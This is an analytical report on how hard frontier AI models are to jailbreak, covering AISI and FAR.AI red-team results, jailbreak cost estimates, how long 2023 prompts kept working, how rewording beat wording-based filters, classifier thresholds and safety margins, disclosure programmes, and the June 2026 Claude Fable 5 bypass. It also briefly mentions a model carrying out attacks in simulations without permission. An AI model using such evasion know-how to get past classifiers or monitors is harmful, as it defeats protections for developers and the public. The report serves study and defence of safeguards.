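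The comparison between subjects is the most useful evidence on whether special safeguards make a jailbreak harder to find, because both times were measured on the same model. But we would have to repeat the test with the biology safeguards switched off to tell how much of the 30-fold gap comes from biology being easier to defend. In Anthropic's replay of its bounty prompts, which came closer to that experiment, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection.

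Protection can be uneven even within one subject. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests directly, without any jailbreak.

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It has since published posts on several new models, but most are about what the models can do or how they misbehave on their own. More recent figures for how long it takes to find a jailbreak have come from a newspaper and OpenAI.

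The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The newspaper does not name the version, but the time matches AISI's test of GPT-5.5. It also reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini. A "major safety gap" could be something less than a universal jailbreak, so this does not quite show that the 2025 finding holds for the models of 2026.

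The seven hours in 2025 were for biology and the six hours in 2026 were for cyberattack, so the similar times don't show that defences stood still. If cyberattack was among the "other harmful requests" that took AISI about 10 minutes in 2025, six hours would be a large improvement. This is a guess, because Davies did not list those requests, but OpenAI did add protection against cyberattack between the two tests.

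### Whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak

Davies says that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to understand harmful requests well enough to refuse them reliably. AISI tested this idea with data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. For each model, it compared the average success rate of selected attacks from the competition with the model's score on GPQA, the set of hard science questions that Anthropic also used to measure how much a jailbreak degrades an answer.

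The result was an R² of 0.097. R² measures how well a straight line drawn through the data predicts one quantity from another:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the robustness AISI measured for model i, ŷᵢ is the robustness the line predicts from that model's GPQA score, and ȳ is the average robustness of all the models. R² would be 1 if the line predicted every model's robustness exactly, and 0 if it did no better than guessing the average every time.

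The R² is 0.097, so capability accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. Knowing a model's GPQA score reduces the typical error in predicting its robustness by only about 5 per cent, because that error is proportional to √(1 − R²), which is about 0.95. Davies describes the trend as slightly positive, meaning more capable models resisted attacks a little better. He also calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability. The competition covered many kinds of harmful request and measured how often attacks worked, not how long they took to find.

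AISI adds that greater capability can make a system easier to attack if the defences do not improve with it. A capable model may be able to interpret a disguised request that a weaker monitoring model cannot. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, between two models instead of within one.

AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying defences. The low R² makes capability an unlikely explanation, but it does not show by itself that effort is the cause, because the plot does not measure effort. Better evidence is that robustness differs between subjects on a single model and that the big improvements followed new layers of protection.

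FAR.AI's results fit the same explanation. Timm and colleagues attribute the most robust safeguards in their test to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent that July. But this pattern covers only a handful of companies, and neither FAR.AI nor AISI compares what they spent. Having some of the right technology is evidently not enough. Google DeepMind has put probes for cyber misuse into public versions of Gemini, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in FAR.AI's test. Its poor results were not necessarily in cyber.

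### What FAR.AI's prices measure

FAR.AI wanted a common measure that did not depend on a company comparing its new model with its old one. Timm and colleagues split known jailbreaks, mostly public ones, into 67 elements and wrote software that can recombine them in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 put together by one experienced red teamer.

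Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in stages. They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in a domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. To count as universal in that domain, a combination had to work on at least 54 of the 72. An automated judge accepted an answer only if it was helpful and relevant and contained at least half the harmful details on a checklist.

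| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted every combination.

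The prices are based on what an attacker would spend trying combinations at random. If a fraction p of combinations work and each costs c dollars to test, the attacker will spend c/p on average to find one that works. On Grok 4.5, p is 0.063, so the attacker would need about 16 attempts. FAR.AI then adjusts for jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another, since a model with ten unrelated weaknesses is easier to break than one with ten versions of the same weakness. It also includes the cost of testing a jailbreak on enough requests to know it is reliable.

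FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one of these results. According to the announcement, $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one of the five domains. It cannot be the cost of an attack on all five, because even the expert-guided search found no universal jailbreak for biology on that model. Cyber was the cheapest domain on Grok 4.5, at $24.

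The judge's errors may partly explain why no universal jailbreaks for biology were counted on Grok 4.5. When people checked a sample of 600 answers, the judge had missed about 24 per cent of the successful ones overall and a third of those in biology. It had wrongly accepted about 2 per cent of the unsuccessful ones. If it missed a third of successes on every jailbreak, one that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent and fail the 75 per cent threshold. The miss rate must have varied between jailbreaks, because the same judge accepted ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. Still, Grok 4.5 may be less secure in biology than a count of zero suggests.

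The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit that assumes a universal jailbreak exists among the combinations. Finding none in 1,000 random attempts gives 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 3 in 1,000 work, which could still leave 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The limit of 3 in 1,000 also means that the counts alone support a smaller gap between the models than the prices do. The rate of 63 in 1,000 on Grok 4.5 is at least 21 times the rate on the two stronger models, while $14,000 is about 240 times $58. The rest of the gap must come from other parts of the calculation, such as what each company charges per request. FAR.AI says other ways of estimating the cost change the amounts but not the ranking.

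An expert would need to spend much less than the table suggests on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, so one or two attempts would usually be enough. Experience mainly helped the expert leave out elements that rarely work, and did not appear to uncover new kinds of weakness. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains, the success rates of the random and expert combinations were closely correlated (a rank correlation of 0.93).

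The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they omit the labour of building it. They are also weak evidence of how useful the answers are, because the judge did not check whether the technical details were correct. Timm and colleagues therefore present the dollar figures as a way to compare models, not as what a criminal would pay.

Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results should not be taken as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security. He is right, and FAR.AI describes its own test as a minimum standard. But the test's narrowness is a weak defence of Gemini, because adding more kinds of attack could reveal more jailbreaks and could not remove the ones FAR.AI found. A better defence would be that Google's account monitoring would have caught someone running these attacks, or that the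 answers were wrong, and FAR.AI's results do not rule out either.

The uneven results also limit what strong safeguards on the best-defended models can achieve. AISI argues that such safeguards give governments and defenders time to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". This time is limited because the cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall, so a dangerous ability that only leading companies can offer today will eventually appear in models with weak safeguards or none. The buffer is shorter if a leading company releases a model that has the same ability but can be jailbroken for $58.

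### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 Sol up to the card's publication on 9 July, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing attacks on them, with no apparent loss of ability. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in the model in the week of 13 July.

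The subject does not explain the difference, because FAR.AI tested cyberattack too.

| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Experts who could revise their methods as they went | Combinations fixed in advance |
| Information | Exact policy wording, live classifier labels and the safety monitor's reasoning | The model's answers |
| Cyber tasks | Included long tasks with many steps | Written answers to 72 requests |
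| Version | Successive versions up to launch | The public version after launch |
| Result | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None |

The most important difference is probably how the two groups searched. FAR.AI deliberately excluded methods that learn from the target's responses, including AISI's automated attack, and tested fixed combinations that are not revised when they fail. AISI's experts can work out why an attempt failed and change it, so they may find a jailbreak that is extremely rare among random combinations.

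AISI also had information that no outsider gets. Its experts could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see why it had flagged a request. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need longer than "within hours", but nobody has measured how much longer. The information was more about the safeguards than the model. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, so knowing how a model was trained does not seem necessary to break it.

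FAR.AI also attacked a later version of the system than AISI did. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI had reported. This can only be part of the explanation, because AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

Salary gives a rough way to compare AISI's hours with FAR.AI's dollars. The New York Times reports that the top salary at AISI, apart from senior leaders, is about $195,000 a year. For someone who works 1,800 hours a year, that is about $108 an hour, so six hours of work would cost about $650. At the same rate, $14,000 would pay for roughly 130 hours. A skilled person can evidently break a strong system for much less money than a random search. But the $650 leaves out the years of practice, the team's tools and the special access, none of which an attacker can easily buy.

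A lot of computing power did not obviously make up for that skill. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip, or about 80 years. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83 per cent of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6 per cent it completed without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10 per cent of the tasks, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it succeeded on none. OpenAI gives no comparable percentage for AISI's jailbreaks, so we cannot say how much better they were.

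Four private red-teaming firms also attacked GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June and continuing for more than a month. They too could see the monitor's reasoning and its classifier labels. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch, but it doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks the firms found or how long each took.

All the AISI jailbreaks that OpenAI describes are for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's protections seem to be weaker for cyber than for biology. On sets of difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6 per cent of the cyber cases, so it missed nearly four times as large a share in cyber. The two sets may not be equally difficult, but we would expect a difference in this direction if a subject with many legitimate uses is harder to police.

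The model's biology safeguards also had gaps. After the model's limited release, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave it high-risk, dual-use and harmless biology questions (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). The model refused 66 per cent of the high-risk questions and answered 99 per cent of the harmless ones. SecureBio says the best models refuse more than 90 per cent of the high-risk set. SecureBio was testing refusals, not searching for jailbreaks, so about a third of the high-risk questions needed no jailbreak.

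That result is compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak for biology on the same model. FAR.AI chose requests with little or no legitimate use, and it found that leading models rarely answered them unless jailbroken. SecureBio may have classed as "high-risk" some requests that OpenAI still allows the model to help with. A model can be hard to jailbreak for everything its developer forbids and still answer questions that a biosecurity specialist would want it to refuse.

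GPT-5.5 shows the same split between the two testers, since AISI broke it in about six hours and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

The four firms that OpenAI hired found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. Astra is newer than any model in FAR.AI's July test. AISI's September 2026 post about Astra covers attacks that the model carried out in simulations without permission, not how easily a user can get past its safeguards. AISI's record on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 is a reason to be cautious about the firms' result.

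## How long jailbreaks last in deployed systems

AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 Sol to find jailbreaks similar to those that OpenAI had worked to fix. OpenAI may have fixed each one quickly without making the next much harder to find. To judge how much constant change protects a model, we need to know how long a jailbreak keeps working in a deployed system and how much effort it takes to find another. Few researchers have measured either, and the most detailed evidence is from 2023.

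### Five changes that can stop a jailbreak

A developer can release a new model, give its current model more safety training, retrain a classifier, write a rule against a known attack, or ban the account behind it. Developers don't routinely publish how long these changes take, so the times below are rough estimates.

| Change | Time needed | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Months | Everyone who moves to the new model |
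| More safety training | Weeks to months | Everyone who uses the updated version |
| Retrained classifier | Days to weeks | All users, in the subjects the classifier covers |
| Rule against a known attack | Possibly hours | All users, but only attacks that match the rule |
| Banned account | Minutes, once the developer notices the misuse | One account |

Piet, Chow and colleagues point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its refusals are often months behind the newest jailbreaks. A developer can update a separate classifier far more often. A probe takes even less compute to train, but its weights fit only one model's activations, so each new model needs a new probe.

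Releasing a new model doesn't stop a jailbreak on the old one while the old one is still available. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's models. OpenAI was offering both versions to software developers at the time, so an attacker could have used whichever was easier to jailbreak.

Banning an account removes one person's access, but the jailbreak still works for anyone else who knows it, and for the same person if they open another account. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that experts also question how well companies can identify which accounts to ban, because companies have to monitor a huge amount of activity and are wary of banning legitimate users.

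### What happened to the jailbreaks of 2023

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared through Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted these into 131 groups of similarly worded prompts. About 91 per cent of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 larger groups circulated for 208 days on average, ranging from 68 to 280.

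These figures measure how long people shared the prompts, not how long the prompts worked. People may keep sharing a prompt after it stops working, or lose interest in it while it still works. Data collection ended in December 2023, when three of the larger groups still had new prompts, so those groups may have lasted longer than the figures suggest.

To test whether the prompts still worked, the team took five from each of the larger groups and combined them with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted. They tried the combinations on three versions of GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

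| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered without a jailbreak | Average for the 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0 per cent | 68.5 per cent | 99.8 per cent |
| June 2023 | 41.3 per cent | 67.1 per cent | 99.7 per cent |
| November 2023 | 41.6 per cent | 10.3 per cent | 47.7 per cent |

The June update made almost no difference, but the November one stopped most of the prompts. A prompt that people were already sharing in March could therefore have worked on the newest version for about eight months. The questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material, which explains why the model answered so many without a jailbreak. The results are about a model's general refusals and might have been different for a subject with its own classifier.

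The November version answered plain questions as often as before, but it refused to do a trivial sum when one of the old jailbreak prompts came with it. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The safeguard seems to have relied heavily on the prompts' wording, because rewording them raised their average success from 10 per cent to between 27 and 39 per cent, depending on the method. The most effective prompt rose from 48 per cent to as much as 86 per cent. Fewer than ten rewordings were typically enough to beat a prompt's previous success rate.

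The update stopped many exact prompts from working, but someone who already had one could often repair it quickly. In terms of the earlier model, L was about eight months and T was small, so an attacker would have had a working jailbreak most of the time. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active account shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly moved on to newer models. However, 79 per cent of the accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once.

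Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested one attack, the most popular on a public jailbreak website, with 100 sensitive questions and judged by hand whether each model answered directly. Between March and June 2023, the share GPT-4 answered under the attack fell from 78 to 31 per cent. On GPT-3.5 it fell only from 100 to 96 per cent, which fits the small change Shen and colleagues found over the same period. OpenAI had updated both models, so a jailbreak's age is a poor guide to whether it still works.

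OpenAI may not have aimed the GPT-4 update at this attack. GPT-4 also answered fewer of the questions when the researchers asked them plainly (5 per cent, down from 21), and it became much worse at following some simple instructions. The share of its answers that followed one requested format fell from 99.5 to 0.5 per cent. Wei and colleagues argued that many jailbreaks depend on the model's tendency to follow instructions, and a change like this could weaken such jailbreaks by accident.

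### Evidence since 2023

Few published studies since then have followed the same attacks through successive versions of a product. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 established attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they worked less well on newer models. It compares models released at different times, so it doesn't show when each method stopped working or whether the developer had targeted that method.

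Resistance to jailbreaks can also decline from one model version to the next. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), Fable 5 resisted matched attacks much better than Claude Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 lost most of that gain. FAR.AI's comparison of two versions of Grok had similarly mixed results.

The ideas behind jailbreaks seem to last much longer than individual prompts. *from safety research prompt to cross model universal* reports that a combination of techniques known for years still worked on many of 23 models, though several recent models resisted it. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested a collection of mostly public jailbreaks on four leading models, and it worked on two of them.

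Public claims of a jailbreak for all models, such as one made in July 2026, are unverified until someone independent tests them. In 2025, the AI security firm HiddenLayer said its technique got past the safeguards of all the leading models, as Tangermann reported in *Enriching Uranium With Dr. Cuddy*. HiddenLayer sells AI security, so it benefits from attention to such weaknesses, and a few alarming answers don't show that a method works reliably. Even if the claim was true, it applied to models such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, which companies have since replaced. FAR.AI's mixed results are a reason to doubt newer claims too.

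There is little evidence that jailbreaks stop working quickly in deployed systems. To measure properly how long they last, someone would have to replay the same attacks on a live service every few days and record when each stopped working. Developers could do this more easily than anyone else.

### Learning from a few observed attacks

Classifiers go out of date as attackers change their methods. To measure how fast, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month's data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent. It still caught about 94 per cent of the attacks, so most public jailbreaks must have resembled earlier ones.

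The team then had the classifier label each week's requests itself and retrained it on those labels. With the threshold set to block one harmless request in a thousand, weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 to 0.3 per cent. The classifier's own labels worked as well as labels from people.

Self-labelling works only if attacks change gradually. If the classifier labels an entirely new kind of attack as harmless, it will then train on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that checks whether a prompt makes a model answer questions it should refuse. This system missed 4.1 per cent of jailbreaks and raised more false alarms, but it caught some new kinds of attack that the classifier missed. Both tests assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier or try to evade it.

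*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for blocking variants of a jailbreak before anyone uses them. Some jailbreaks will still work at first, but the method aims to block the whole family once the developer has seen one or two examples. A language model generates about 1,000 similar attacks from an observed one, each for other harmful requests. The developer then trains an input classifier on these attacks and on harmless requests, and sets its threshold so that the system blocks no more harmless requests than before.

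The team tested this on three models, including GPT-4o, with six published kinds of attack. After the classifier had learned from one example of each kind, new attacks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. When the team modified the attacks in ways the classifier had not seen, they succeeded less than 1/15 as often as before. Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. Without them, an average of 12 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3 per cent with the full set.

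Peng and colleagues also tried rules that match patterns in the text. These reduced the success of the original kinds of attack more than fifteenfold but were considerably less effective against the modified ones. GPT-3.5 had the same weakness in November 2023, when it recognised old jailbreaks but often missed reworded ones.

The experiment is good evidence that a classifier can generalise from one example to close relatives. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the researchers chose the modified attacks in advance. A real attacker could keep trying until something worked, and Peng and colleagues accept that someone who knew how the defence learned might design attacks that evade it. The test also started from attacks that the developer had already noticed.

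Developers may take longer to notice a jailbreak than to fix it. If monitoring had a 1 per cent chance of catching each harmful exchange, independently of the others, someone who needed answers to twenty questions would have an 82 per cent chance of getting them all before the developer noticed anything. With a 10 per cent chance of catching each exchange, this would fall to 12 per cent. Peng and colleagues therefore think rapid response is suited to stopping misuse that takes many exchanges, or attackers who first try a jailbreak on minor requests. It offers little protection if a single answer can do serious harm.

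Developers use at least parts of this approach. Anthropic looks for attacks in the conversations it stores, and it retrained a classifier in June 2026 after a reported bypass. But developers have published very little about how quickly such repairs reach users or how well they stop variants that nobody has tried.

### Reporting a jailbreak to the developer

A developer can also learn of a jailbreak from the person who found it. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately and waits, often for a few months, before publishing it. In *From bugs to bypasses*, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explored how to adapt this practice to AI safeguards.

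The NCSC and AISI suggest bounty programmes, which pay for reports of safeguard bypasses, and disclosure programmes, which give people a way to submit such reports. According to Professional Security, the advice draws on the NCSC's existing guidance for software and on AISI's experience of testing leading models and judging a public red-teaming competition. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two bodies see bounties such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's as a useful way to find weaknesses after launch.

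A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and confirm that the flaw is gone. A jailbreak fix is harder to confirm, because a developer that retrains a classifier can check the reported attack and the variants it thinks of, but not every other wording that might work.

Many companies that sell AI products have no suitable way to receive reports of weaknesses. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 of these companies and found that 36 per cent had no reporting channel at all. Only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

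Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

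The non-disclosure agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties can last indefinitely. It is unclear whether a participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. One company could therefore fix a jailbreak that still works elsewhere. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids this problem, because anyone can use it without such an agreement and report the same method to other companies. But the channel doesn't pay for reports, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

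Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, because Peng and colleagues' experiment shows that a developer can block a known family of jailbreaks quickly, but doing so doesn't remove the weakness in the model that makes such attacks possible. Even a partial fix seems better than leaving a working jailbreak in place.

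Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, inform every affected company and set a reasonable deadline for fixes. It would also publish how long each model's developer took to fix the reported flaws, which would provide some of the missing evidence about how long jailbreaks last. Computer security has had a similar body since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that body, but it will work only if AI companies cooperate.

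### Jailbreaks that stay private or unrepaired

The Indian Express reports that some people who find a jailbreak keep it private so that they can use it before the developer fixes it. In 2023, Shen and colleagues saw some Discord members ask others not to post prompts publicly in case developers noticed. One group of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to public websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

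Studies of public prompts may underestimate how long private ones last, because developers can read public forums. A new model or a retrained classifier can still stop a private jailbreak, but its owner can find out only by trying it, and each attempt may expose it to the developer's monitoring. Nobody outside the groups that keep these jailbreaks private knows how many exist or how long they last.

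Reporting a jailbreak to the developer doesn't guarantee a fix either. According to The Indian Express, the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a way to get Claude to attack computer networks, and the method still worked weeks later. Blocking it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences. In cybersecurity especially, a jailbreak may keep working because the developer decides that blocking it would hinder legitimate users too much.

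### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

Shen and colleagues also tried their 2023 prompts on Vicuna, an open-weight model released that March. The most effective prompt got answers to 95 per cent of the questions. Anyone who still has a copy of that version can get the same result with that prompt, even though the prompt may have stopped working on ChatGPT years ago. Vicuna is weak by current standards, so this jailbreak matters little, but a more capable open-weight model would keep its weaknesses in the same way.

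The owner of a copy can remove the model's trained refusals instead of using a jailbreak. This used to be very complicated, but Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told The Indian Express that people can now do it from a phone.

How long AISI's "adaptation buffer" lasts therefore depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. The gap may be longer or shorter for a specific dangerous skill. If it were six months, preventing all jailbreaks of a hosted model would keep that skill from attackers for only about half a year, unless the developers of open-weight models kept the skill out of their models.

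## The Claude Fable 5 bypass of June 2026

Developers seldom explain publicly how they fixed a jailbreak or how long it took. Anthropic did so for Claude Fable 5 because a reported bypass had led the US government to restrict the model three days after its release. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much a bypass matters if it isn't a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic has since proposed a scale for measuring this.

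### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic says that in the month before the release, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards. Its own staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. Anthropic says that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

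Two days after the release, Amazon called US officials to share a report on how its researchers had bypassed the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The researchers had got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The warning surprised many people because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. But Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* repeats a Politico claim that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, Amazon may not have set out to raise an alarm.

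On Friday 12 June, senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued over three calls that the bypass was narrow. The talks failed, and at 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no immediate, reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

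The two sides' accounts of that day are hard to reconcile, and both come from unnamed sources. A senior White House official said the controls were a last resort after officials had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company suddenly had 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

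The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The government's reasons

The government does not appear to have published Amazon's report or a technical assessment of its own. Its reasons are known mainly from letters that reporters saw and from unnamed officials.

In a letter to Amodei on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report (The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg's reporters read the same letter and concluded that Lutnick had given no basis for the restrictions, though he had cited laws about technology that an adversary's military could use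 for intelligence (The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). The letter may have identified a general risk without explaining why this bypass made it worse.

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government said the bypass gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos 5. If this were true, the safeguards would have failed at their main purpose, which is to make Fable 5 suitable for the public. Anthropic disputes the government's claim. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of using the same method. Financial Express notes that the evidence for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic says the White House never raised it in their conversations.

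Other complaints were about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). These complaints may help explain why the government acted so quickly, but they are not evidence of how dangerous the bypass was.

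People close to Anthropic say the government knew about the release in advance. One told Axios that officials had not objected, and another told Reuters that officials had approved it. Reuters also quoted export-control specialists who doubted the department had authority to issue the order, because its regulations do not cover remote access to a model.

### Whether the bypass gave attackers anything new

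Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had said on 12 June that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

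This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence about what the bypass could do. If researchers try a bypass only on easy flaws, weaker models will match the results whether or not it could have exposed hard ones. To find out, someone would have to try the same bypass on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it has not described such a test.

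More than 80 security specialists, including executives at Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Steptoe's *The AI in your practice can vanish by government order* quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". According to Willison (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the government's report at Anthropic's request and without pay, and judged that it described ordinary defensive work. Her opinion carries more weight than the letter on the technical question because most of the signatories had probably not seen the report, although Anthropic chose her to review it.

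### The safety margin

Anthropic also argued that the bypass had worked only on requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. These classifiers sort cyber requests into four categories, which Anthropic described after the model returned.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
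| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, managing networks | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The safety margin consists of harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

To see how a margin helps against jailbreaks, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 50. A request for an attack tool scores 80, and a harmless request to check some code scores 40. If a jailbreak lowers every score by 35 points, the request for the attack tool falls to 45 and gets through. If the developer then widens the margin by lowering the threshold to 30, the classifier blocks that request even with the jailbreak. The classifier now also blocks the harmless request, unless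 the user applies the jailbreak, which lowers its score to 5.

A margin helps less against an attack that finds a blind spot. If a jailbreak lowered scores by 60 points, the request for the attack tool would fall to 20 and be allowed under either threshold.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three types: minor, narrow harmful and universal. It is most concerned about universal ones, and generally rates narrow harmful ones as low to moderate in severity because each unlocks little. It considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor, so none had got past the margin and the ambiguous requests beyond it.

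The flaws in Amazon's report fit that description if other models could find them too. The code showing how to exploit a flaw fits less well, because Anthropic lists writing exploits as high-risk and makes no exception for exploits that weaker models could write. Anthropic could reply that a simple demonstration is not a usable attack, and that programmers need such demonstrations to check their repairs. That is reasonable, but it makes the category depend on a judgement about the output as well as on the kind of task.

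The three types also combine two separate questions, how harmful the unlocked behaviour is and how many behaviours a method unlocks. A method that worked on every request in the safety margin and none beyond it would be broad but minor. A report with a few successful examples shows only the least that a method can do, so further testing may show that a seemingly minor jailbreak is broader.

### The repair and its cost

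Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

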